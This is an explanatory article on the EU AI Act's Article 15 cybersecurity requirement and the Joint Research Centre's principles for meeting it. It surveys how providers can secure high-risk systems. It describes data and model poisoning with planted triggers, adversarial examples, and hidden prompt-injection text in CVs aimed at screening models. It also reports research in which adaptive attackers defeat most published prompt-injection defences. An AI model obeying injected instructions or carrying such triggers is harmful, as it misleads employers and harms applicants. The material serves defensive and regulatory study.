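# The Joint Research Centre on how to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement

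## What Article 15 requires and what the JRC published on it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act prohibits a few practices, requires disclosure for systems such as chatbots, and leaves most other AI alone. It is strictest with high-risk systems, which must meet technical requirements before a provider may put them on the EU market. A provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Cybersecurity is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 15 sets it out.

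The requirement is hard to meet because some of the attacks in Article 15 exploit the way machine-learning models work, and researchers know of no reliable defence against them inside the model. In 2023 and 2024 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, published three texts that are relevant to how a provider can still comply.

### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first is that it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU product safety law listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second is that its use is listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as biometric identification. Laura Jugel, a legal officer at the Commission's AI Office, gives medical devices and employment as examples of high-risk areas in her April 2025 slides,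 *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*. According to the same slides, spam filters and AI in video games face no rules.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed where Article 15 applies. AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or similar ends no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Article 15 also no longer applies directly to machinery, as was already the case for civil aviation. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the other product groups, including medical devices, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where sector law already protects people equally well, and there it may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15. Medical device makers therefore cannot yet be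 sure how much of Article 15 will apply to them.

### Robustness and cybersecurity in the text

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act sets out ethical principles for AI in general and makes some of them binding for high-risk systems. Article 15 is one of these binding rules, but its wording is general. Its first paragraph, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life, but gives no figures. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider has tested the system too.

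Paragraph 4 deals with robustness and applies whether or not anyone intends harm. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, in particular when it interacts with people or other systems. Suggested measures include backup and fail-safe plans. The paragraph also covers feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning after release takes in its own biased outputs as new input.

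Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which leaves room to argue about how much protection a given system needs.

The same mistake by a model can fall under either paragraph, depending on its cause. If a face-recognition gate mistakes one traveller for another, that is a robustness problem when the cause is bad light, but a cybersecurity problem when the traveller caused the error by wearing glasses with a specially printed pattern. Machine-learning researchers would call both robustness problems. They use the term *adversarial robustness* for the degree to which a model keeps giving correct outputs when an attacker chooses the inputs, which the Act covers in paragraph 5.

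Paragraph 5 then turns to AI-specific vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that come from how a model is trained or works, as opposed to ordinary software flaws. It lists the following (the examples are invented):

- **Data poisoning:** an attacker manipulates the training data. Someone slips CVs containing an odd phrase, all marked "hired", into the records from which a recruitment system learns, and the system later favours anyone who uses the phrase.
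- **Model poisoning:** an attacker tampers with a pre-trained component that goes into the system. A provider builds on a free image model from a public repository, unaware that its uploader trained it to fail whenever a certain symbol appears.
- **Adversarial examples, or evasion:** an attacker alters an input, often slightly, so that the model makes a mistake. A few changed pixels in a medical scan, too faint for a radiologist to see, make the model miss a tumour.
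- **Confidentiality attacks:** an attacker extracts information that should stay secret, such as training data or the model itself. An outsider queries a diagnostic model thousands of times and works out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data.
- **Model flaws:** the model has a weakness that no attacker put there. A credit-scoring model has learned to treat one rare job title as a sign of wealth, and applicants who find out begin to claim it.

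Confidentiality attacks and model flaws fit paragraph 5 badly. The paragraph opens with attempts to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance", but copying a patient's data alters none of these, and a flaw is not an attack. The sensible reading is that a flaw comes under paragraph 5 once a third party can exploit it, and otherwise under paragraph 4. "Unauthorised" must refer to the manipulation, not to the act of sending an input. A job applicant may submit a CV, including one that carries hidden text for the model. If that permission made the applicant an authorised party, the reference to adversarial examples would cover almost nothing.

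A provider must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these attacks. A provider who cannot prevent every adversarial example can still work on detecting and responding to them, which matters a good deal for the JRC's approach.

### How a provider can show compliance

The provider has to document that the system meets the requirements, and there is more than one way to do it.

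The usual way to comply with EU product law is to follow a harmonised standard, a voluntary European standard written at the Commission's request to support a particular law. The Commission starts by issuing a standardisation request, a formal order that fixes what the standards must cover. For the AI Act, the order went to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 drafts the standards. The Commission does not write the text, and in a reply to the European Ombudsman it described its representatives as observers and counsellors. It checks the result, and according to its *General FAQ*, each harmonised standard will include an annex that maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses.

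Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, a provider who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means the law presumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Under Article 40, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". If a cybersecurity standard left out model poisoning, the presumption would not extend to it. This is hypothetical for now. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing that the Parliament's research service has since updated, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management.

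A provider may also do without a standard and argue from Article 15 itself that its measures are appropriate. This is more work, and for some products it rules out self-assessment. Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the 2026 regulation, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications" that the Commission adopts in their place, covering *all* the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Even if the only gap were in the cybersecurity standard, such a manufacturer would need an outside assessor.

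According to the European Commission's *Article 42* page, a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is also presumed to conform with Article 15, again only for what the certificate covers.

Then there is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", whether or not they contain AI. Many high-risk systems will fall under both laws. People often summarise the link between them by saying that a system which meets the Cyber Resilience Act also meets Article 15. The final text is stricter. Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act contains three conditions, and a system must satisfy every one:

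1. The product meets that law's essential cybersecurity requirements.
2. The manufacturer's processes meet its requirements for handling vulnerabilities.
3. The EU declaration of conformity, the document in which the manufacturer vouches for the product, demonstrates that the product achieves the level of protection *required under Article 15*.

The third condition removes most of the shortcut, because to sign such a declaration a manufacturer has to work out what Article 15 demands of its product and show that the product meets those demands. Under Recital 51 of the same law, the manufacturer's risk assessment should also take account of data poisoning and adversarial attacks and, where relevant, of risks to fundamental rights. The manufacturer does avoid duplicate paperwork. By default it goes through one conformity assessment, under the AI Act's procedure, though some products that the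 Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical must use that law's stricter procedures for the cybersecurity part. The route does not cover accuracy or robustness, so the manufacturer still needs separate evidence for paragraph 4 of Article 15.

Since July 2026, the AI Act has also contained this rule, in a new Article 42(3) that refers to the conditions of Article 12(1). A recital of the amending regulation states the rule more loosely and mentions the declaration only as a limit on what the manufacturer can claim. Recitals help to interpret articles but cannot override them, so all three conditions still apply.

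### When the rules apply

No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the date from which the rules apply from 2 August 2026 to **2 December 2027** for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to **2 August 2028** for AI in Annex I products. Its recitals give the late arrival of standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the postponement. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 in the Official Journal, which published it on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later. The European Parliament's briefing gives 29 May 2026 as the date of adoption, but the Official Journal is the authentic source.

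According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Cyber Resilience Act's rule on high-risk AI starts to apply on 11 December 2027. The AI Act's cybersecurity requirement starts to apply to providers in Annex III fields nine days earlier, so they cannot rely on the rule during those nine days.

Some older systems are exempt from the high-risk rules. If a provider lawfully places even one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, later units are exempt too, unless the design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption leaves a gap in cybersecurity, because attacks improve while the design stays largely the same.

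### The JRC and its three publications

The JRC carries out research for the Commission's policy departments. It has no power to interpret the AI Act, and its reports do not bind providers, national authorities or courts. The 2024 policy brief carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect an official position of the Commission. The Act separately provides for formal Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15.

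Still, officials of DG CONNECT, the Commission department in charge of the Act, wrote the three papers together with JRC scientists. Tatjana Evas and Antoine-Alexandre André of DG CONNECT and Josep Soler Garrido of the JRC co-wrote all three. Readers can reasonably treat the papers as a guide to how the people closest to the Act understood it, but it would be unwise to rely on them as a legal defence.

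The earliest publication is *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*, by Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023), dated 17 May 2023. They compared the standards that JTC 21 was then considering with the requirements of the future Act. They found that international standards partly covered the requirements, and recommended what European standards should add.

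The Joint Research Centre published *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, the main text of the three, on 11 September 2023. In it, Henrik Junklewitz, Ronan Hamon and four colleagues explain how a high-risk system could meet Article 15 given the limits of current defences, and set out four guiding principles for doing so.

The last is a short Joint Research Centre policy brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, by Soler Garrido and six colleagues. It came out on 24 October 2024, as the lawyer Tom Whittaker noted in an overview of the same name. It was meant to describe to the people drafting the standards what the final Act needed from them in ten areas, including cybersecurity. It gives the Act's old application dates.

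Only the brief deals with the Act as adopted. Both 2023 texts analyse the Commission's proposal of April 2021, so some of their references don't match the final Act. The proposal covered robustness in paragraph 3 of Article 15 and cybersecurity in paragraph 4. These are now paragraphs 4 and 5 because a paragraph on benchmarks was added before them. Annex II of the proposal is now Annex I, and its recital 61, on standards, is now recital 121. The Cyber Resilience Act was also still a proposal at the time, with the rule on high-risk AI in *Article 8* (2022) instead of Article 12.

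The wording also changed between the proposal and the final Act. The proposal named data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, and required measures to "prevent and control for" attacks. The final Act added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks, along with measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks. The definition of an AI system changed too. The proposal defined it as software developed with certain listed techniques, while the final Act, as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6* page, defines it as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Both versions of Article 15 still apply the requirement to the AI system, and the September 2023 report starts from that term.

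## Securing the whole system instead of the model alone

The first guiding principle in the Joint Research Centre's September 2023 report is that the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole, and not directly to the model or any other component. The model is the trained part of the system, which turns an input into a score, a label or a piece of text. Most of the rest is ordinary software and hardware, such as databases, network links, programs that prepare the input or check the output, and the screens that staff work with.

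Because Article 15 applies to the whole system and not just the model, a provider can make up for a model that attackers can fool, for instance by keeping attackers away from the input or by catching bad outputs before anyone acts on them. On the JRC's reading, a system can comply even if nobody knows how to secure its model fully, as long as other measures effectively mitigate the risks.

Looking at the whole system also makes practical sense. *Putting Adversarial Machine Learning to the Test* (2022), by Hamon and Junklewitz, who also co-wrote the report, had already pointed out that real attackers try to keep their costs down, so attacks on a model only matter if nothing simpler achieves the same thing. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) reports that ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical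 ones, at least for someone who already has access. For example, a job applicant who gets hold of a password for the recruitment database can simply change the score, even if the provider has spent its whole security budget on hardening the model.

### From Article 9 to the parts of a system

The second principle is that compliance requires a security risk assessment to identify who could attack the system, how, and what harm they could cause, and to choose measures against those risks. The JRC describes two levels of assessment.

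The upper level is the risk management system that Article 9 requires for every high-risk system, and it covers much more than security. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The provider must also add any risks found through monitoring after release, and adopt measures to address the risks. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and overall. The provider repeats this process throughout the system's life.

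The cybersecurity assessment is part of that process. It starts from the system's actual design and the place where people will use it, and identifies how an attacker could cause the harms in question. The result is a set of requirements for individual components.

A tool that ranks CVs, which is high-risk under Annex III, shows how this goes. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe the usual stages. Software extracts the contents of the CV, converts them into numerical vectors, scores them against the job description and produces a shortlist, from which a recruiter chooses. Suppose the provider has identified one hazard at the upper level: qualified applicants lose out to people who manipulate the tool. At the lower level it goes through the system looking for ways to do that. The result might look like this (the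 requirements are invented):

| Part of the system | What an attacker could do | Requirement for that part |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Hide text in a CV that software reads and people can't see | Pass on only what is visible on the page |
| Scoring model | Word a CV so that the model overrates it | Keep score changes below a fixed limit in tests with manipulated CVs |
| Model supplier | Plant a trigger phrase before delivery | Use only versions that the provider has verified and tested |
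| Score database | Log in and change a score | Restrict access and log every change |
| Recruiter's screen | Count on a busy recruiter not opening the CV | Show the CV next to the score |

None of these is a legal requirement in itself. Only the system has to satisfy Article 15, so the provider can tighten one row and relax another. If the text extraction reliably removes hidden text, the model needs less resistance to it. The provider also has to consider how the Act's requirements affect each other. For example, the logs required by Article 12 contain a lot of applicants' data, which gives attackers something new to steal.

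Other researchers have broken down the legal duty from the text of the Act. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in Article 15, six of which concern risks specific to AI. The toolkit by Punzi and colleagues turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for recruitment systems. Lists like these keep a provider from forgetting things, but the provider can't use them to decide whether to spend money on preventing a planted trigger phrase or a stolen password, because that depends on the particular system.

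The assessment also needs information that the provider may not have. Many recruitment tools are built on another company's general-purpose model, but the tool's provider is still responsible for compliance. Punzi and colleagues note that the model's developer has to give this provider only high-level documentation, while the details of training go to the AI Office and national authorities. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information is necessary, though a small software firm has little bargaining power. The firm can test how easily a CV fools the model, and test again whenever the developer changes it, but testing is much less help against a trigger phrase that nobody knows to look for.

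Even with full information, the methods are immature. *Three Challenges to Secure AI Systems in the Context of AI Regulations* (Hamon, Junklewitz and colleagues, 2024) lists the assessment of AI-specific risks among the unsolved problems and finds no established cybersecurity practices tailored to AI systems. The paper appeared a year after the report that made such an assessment a condition of compliance, and all four of its authors worked at the JRC.

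### High risk in law, limited risk of attack

The Act's risk classes are based on what *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) calls an abstract risk assessment by the EU legislator and the Commission. They considered kinds of use and the harm that could follow, whether or not anyone attacks the system. A cybersecurity assessment covers one system and the people who might attack it, so a system that is legally high-risk may carry only limited cybersecurity risk.

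The JRC gives the example of a system that trained staff run locally and whose inputs no adversary controls. A hospital program that reads scans from the ward's own scanner, on a computer with no network connection, would fit this description. A wrong reading could kill a patient, so it makes sense for the law to class the program as high-risk. But an outsider would need access to the scanner or the computer to feed it an adversarial example. The program might therefore be acceptably secure against this kind of attack even if researchers can easily fool its model in a laboratory.

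Isolation doesn't protect against earlier attacks, such as poisoned training data or a tampered component. The risk can also rise without any change to the model. If the hospital later lets patients upload scans from home, people outside the hospital control the input, and the old assessment no longer holds.

Applicants control the input to a CV-ranking tool from its first day of use, and they all want a high score. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined about 200,000 real CVs that the recruitment company hireEZ had collected over several years. Around 1% contained hidden text aimed at screening software, and the share had grown noticeably in the last year or two. The researchers deliberately did not test whether the text worked, according to Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI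 Hiring Tools*, and some applicants may have used a template without knowing what was in it. The 1% therefore measures only how often such inputs arrive.

### Defence in layers

The third principle is that security requires an integrated and continuous approach that combines proven cybersecurity practices with AI-specific controls. The proven practices include access control, logging and software updates. The AI-specific controls include checks on training data and filters for manipulated inputs. These measures are layered so that if an attacker gets past one, another may still stop the attack.

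Some invented figures show how much this can achieve. Say an attacker reaches the input with a probability of 0.05, fools the model with a probability of 0.6, and then escapes a later check with a probability of 0.2. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is

0.05 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.006,

or six in a thousand, with a model that fails more often than not. Halving the model's failure rate would halve the result. So would halving the attacker's chance of reaching the input, and for many systems that is probably far easier.

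Now give everyone access, as with the CV tool. The first factor becomes 1, and a single attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Over 20 independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.12)²⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The 20 attempts could come from different people. At the rate Zhang and colleagues found, a vacancy with 2,000 applications would attract about 20 CVs with hidden text. In the closed system, an attacker who must first get in and then makes 20 attempts has a success probability of about 0.05 × 0.92, or 4.6%, so access control still provides most of the protection.

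Real attempts are rarely independent, so the chance of success can be lower or higher than 92%. If all 20 applicants downloaded the same template and the check recognises it, they all fail. Someone who sees the results and adapts will do better.

### When layers fail together

Multiplying the figures is valid only if 0.2 is the probability that an input which has already fooled the model also escapes the check. A provider who tests the check on the model's everyday mistakes is measuring a different probability, which may be much lower.

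Suppose the check is a second language model that rereads each CV, and the sentence that fools the first model always fools the second. Then the last factor is 1. In the closed system, the probability of success rises fivefold, from 0.006 to 0.03. With open access, it is 0.6 per attempt, so the probability of at least one success in three independent attempts is about 94%, compared with 92% in 20 attempts before.

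*ResumeShield* (2026) tests a defence for CV screening that has three filtering stages and a fourth that puts the applicant's text in a fenced-off section. The operator's instructions tell the model to treat everything in that section as data and never as orders. The test used synthetic CVs with nine ways of hiding text, and some of the attacks were reworded to get around the filter. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the outcome of the screening. With all three filters and no fence, 16.7% of attacks still worked, while none worked against the fence alone. Presumably the filters tend to miss the same wordings, and the fence works in a different way.

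The zero deserves some caution, since the same project produced both the defence and the test. The fence also depends on the model following the instruction to ignore orders in the CV, so testing the fence is partly testing the model again. More than 90% of the hidden prompts that Zhang and colleagues found contained no explicit instruction. A fence may do little against hidden text such as a list of skills the applicant doesn't have, because the model is supposed to score skills. Removing invisible text before it reaches the model would be a better defence against that.

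The JRC's text partly addresses the problem of shared failures. Measures outside the model help a provider comply only if they *effectively* mitigate the risk, and a check that fails whenever the model fails does not. This is right, but it means the provider has to test the layers together, with attacks designed to beat all of them. Article 9 gives some support for this because it requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand. A provider could set such a threshold for all the layers combined.

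Access control can't keep hostile inputs out of every system. A recruitment tool, for example, has to accept CVs from strangers. The JRC acknowledges that for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies, it may not be feasible to comply at all. A provider could still reduce what an attacker stands to gain. If the tool only decides the order in which a recruiter reads the CVs, and the recruiter reads all of them, a manipulated score does much less damage, but the employer also saves much less time.

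### Gaps in the legal text

Nolte, Rateike and Finck discuss the problem of combined measures from a legal perspective in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They observe that machine-learning researchers mostly test models, whereas Article 15 applies to systems. Someone therefore has to assess each component and combine the results into an assessment of the whole system, and the Act does not explain how. The solutions also depend on one another, which can change the result substantially. In the example above, the same three components produced 0.006 or 0.03, depending only on how two of them failed. The JRC's answer is for the provider to address the problem in the risk assessment, but it gives no formula for solving it.

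They also criticise the term "model flaws" as vague, and point out that paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, while paragraph 4, on robustness, mentions technical and organisational measures. The JRC's example of a low-risk system relies on training staff, which is an organisational measure, so the example would be weaker if paragraph 5 left no room for such measures.

That reading is probably too narrow. The paragraph's first sentence, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires systems to be resilient without restricting the means. Article 9 lists training for deployers, the organisations that use the system, among the possible risk management measures. The JRC's third principle covers procedures as well as technology, and the scope of the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, as listed on iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page, includes organisational solutions. Still,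 a provider would be unwise to rely on staff training alone while the wording stays as it is.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the list of vulnerabilities in Article 15(5) is a poor fit for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending email or making purchases with little supervision. The wider duty to manage risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, partly makes up for this. The poor fit is a good argument for the second principle, because a provider who only checked the list could miss the attacks that matter most for an agent. A proper assessment of who might attack the agent and how is more likely to find them.

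### Article 55 and duties on the model itself

The first principle needs a qualification because the JRC analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The final Act has such rules, and Article 55 applies to the most powerful of these models, those with "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train the model, a threshold that is under review according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, more than two years before the first providers of high-risk systems have to comply with Article 15.

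The text on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* page requires the developer to ensure adequate cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's cybersecurity duties therefore no longer apply only to systems, although Jugel's April 2025 slides for the AI Office still listed "Focus on AI systems" as a feature of the Act. Article 15's cybersecurity requirement still applies only to systems.

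The two duties protect against largely different things. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft of the model, cyberattacks and the circumvention of safety measures, and suggests securing servers and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Circumventing safety measures comes closest to the evasion attacks in Article 15, since users often do it with carefully worded inputs. But a CV can trick a model into giving it an undeserved top score without circumventing any safety measure. A recruitment provider who builds on one of these models gets a component that is harder to steal or tamper with, but still has to protect its system against such CVs.

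## Adversarial robustness and the limits of the state of the art

The JRC relies on measures outside the model because defences inside it are weak. Its fourth guiding principle deals with this weakness and its legal consequences. The argument has five steps:

1. The Commission's standardisation request ties the AI Act standards to the state of the art, meaning generally accepted practice and not the latest research.
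2. For newer kinds of model, no generally accepted defence inside the model deals fully with AI-specific attacks.
3. The standards will therefore not include such a defence.
4. Measures elsewhere in the system can often fill the gap.
5. Where they can't, a high-risk system may be unable to comply with Article 15.

The JRC uses "state of the art" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. A new defence, even the best available, doesn't count until engineers have enough experience with it to accept it as good practice. The final Act fits this reading, since Article 8 requires providers to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A provider may still use a newer defence, but then can't rely on a presumption of conformity and has to prove that the defence works.

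The amount of accepted practice depends on the technology. The JRC roughly sorts machine learning into three classes by maturity: long-established methods such as decision trees, deep neural networks, and recent very large models. The JRC team's 2024 article, *Three Challenges to Secure AI Systems in the Context of AI Regulations*, lists the diversity and complexity of AI technologies as one challenge, alongside assessing AI-specific risks and developing secure systems. Defences that suit a decision tree are of little use for a chatbot. The article also calls for continuous alignment between legal requirements and what the technology can do, while the 2023 report is mostly about how a provider can comply using existing technology.

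### How researchers measure robustness

Most of the evidence on defences inside the model comes from image classifiers, for which researchers have an exact definition of robust accuracy. Take a model f and n test images x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ. An attacker may add to each image a change δ whose size ‖δ‖ is at most ε. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under the worst such change:

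RA(ε) = (1/n) × Σᵢ min_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, so an image scores 0 if even one δ makes the model misclassify it. With ε = 0, the formula gives ordinary accuracy.

Researchers cannot try every possible δ, so they run attacks instead. When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper limit on the true figure.

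The best-known leaderboard, RobustBench, uses a standard set of four attack methods. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its 186 robust models with ordinary ones. These are the results for the most robust model on each of three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Largest change per colour value | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
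| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

A change of 4/255 means four steps on a scale of 256 levels, which people hardly notice. The most robust ImageNet model gets 38% of images wrong under attack, compared with 21% without one. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Either progress has slowed or researchers have moved on to language models, and in either case providers have no better image classifier to use.

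### Defences inside an image classifier

Many defences seemed to work until researchers tested them with stronger attacks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, describe how one team bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another defeated 13 defences. The three approaches they consider to have held up are adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification.

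**Adversarial training** puts attacks into the training. For each training image, the developer searches for a small change that fools the current model, gives the changed image its correct label and adjusts the model to get it right. The search has to start again after each adjustment, because the model has changed. In symbols, the developer looks for the model parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) × Σᵢ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

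where L measures how wrong the model is. If the search takes ten steps, training costs roughly eleven times as much computing as usual. The result is a model that does better against the changes it trained on, without any guarantee.

**Randomised smoothing** does give a guarantee. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and returns the class that the model picks most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class comes up with probability p (above one half), no change smaller than

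R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. This is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 such values. If an attacker spreads a change of 0.64 evenly over them, each moves by less than half a step on the 256-level scale. The guarantee is real but covers very little, and as Vassilev and colleagues point out, it is usually available for only some of the test images.

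**Formal verification** proves mathematically that no permitted change to the input can alter a network's answer. It works for small networks, but the computation required rises steeply with size, and the methods can't handle every operation that modern models use.

All three approaches tend to reduce accuracy. One explanation is that models rely partly on patterns that are useful for prediction but meaningless to people and easy for an attacker to alter. A model that learns to ignore these patterns loses some useful information. Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Bunzel found that recent robust models come closer to the accuracy of ordinary models than early robust models did, but that a gap remains. Compared with ordinary models of exactly the same architecture, the robust ones were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the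 benchmark.

Article 15 requires accuracy as well as cybersecurity, so a provider has to weigh this loss against the protection. Take the ImageNet figures, and assume that an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong. If attackers control a share q of the images, the ordinary model still makes fewer mistakes overall as long as

0.910 × (1 − q) > 0.788 × (1 − q) + 0.621 × q,

which is true for any q below about 16%. Counting mistakes is crude, because attackers choose the ones that benefit them most. But for a hospital program that only reads scans from the ward's own scanner, q is close to zero. Adversarial training could make such a system worse for patients while protecting them from an attack that hardly anyone is in a position to carry out.

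### Language models and attackers who adapt

Researchers have no agreed equivalent of ε for language models, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. They usually report the share of attacks that succeed, which depends heavily on the attacker.

Prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or a CV, is the attack that matters most for high-risk systems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically tested against a fixed collection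 of known attacks or automated attacks that took no account of the defence.

Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker adapt to each defence and use plenty of computing power. They used three kinds of automated search and an online contest with more than 500 participants. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of attacks succeeded.

The difference was large for two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Spotlighting marks off the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On a benchmark for AI agents, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and the contestants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. The fence in the ResumeShield project works on a similar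 idea to Spotlighting, so its perfect score is probably a poor guide to what a determined applicant could do.

These figures show that an attacker can break the defences, not how often attackers will. A job applicant, for example, usually gets one attempt and no feedback. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests a more limited attacker, who may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds or must reuse pages developed against a different agent. That is closer to what many providers face. But the paper also cites another team that bypassed all eight of the prompt injection defences it tested. It describes adaptive testing of web agents as still limited in scope, so the field lacks accepted tests as well as accepted defences.

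Vassilev and colleagues similarly conclude that current measures against prompt injection do not fully protect against all attack techniques. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. This suggests that training which only makes bad behaviour rarer will never rule it out completely, although the result doesn't show that an attacker can find the prompt with reasonable effort.

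### Where the JRC's claim holds best and least

The evidence supports the JRC most clearly for language models that read text from strangers and for image classifiers when attackers control the image. It also supports the JRC on planted triggers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, these triggers can survive later safety training, and researchers have described a kind that is undetectable in theory, though nobody knows yet whether it is practical.

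The claim is weaker for simple models. Suppose a credit-scoring model adds up an applicant's d features, each multiplied by a weight w. If an applicant can shift every feature by at most ε, the score can move by at most

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

The provider can calculate this exactly and see which decisions an applicant could overturn. No large neural network can be checked so easily. But long-established methods are not automatically secure. Researchers have poisoned the training data of some of them, including linear regression models.

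Some attacks are also easier to detect or defend against than others. Ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal poisoning that ruins a model's overall performance, but they may miss poisoning aimed at a few cases. Developers can counter attempts to find out whether someone's record was in the training data by using differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits the influence of any single record. It reduces accuracy, but its guarantee doesn't depend on predicting the attacker's method.

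In some fields, the form of the data restricts the attacker too. An altered computer program still has to run, and altered network traffic still has to follow network protocols, so attacks developed for images often produce useless results in these fields.

"No accepted defence deals fully with the attacks" is therefore a fair statement about evasion attacks on newer models. It would be an exaggeration if applied to everything listed in Article 15(5), and providers shouldn't use it as an excuse to omit the defences that do exist.

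### Do small changes matter in practice?

Real attackers may rarely bother with invisible changes to pixels, but some do try to fool machine-learning systems in other ways. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. The face-recognition service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, including people who wore masks or showed pictures of someone else.

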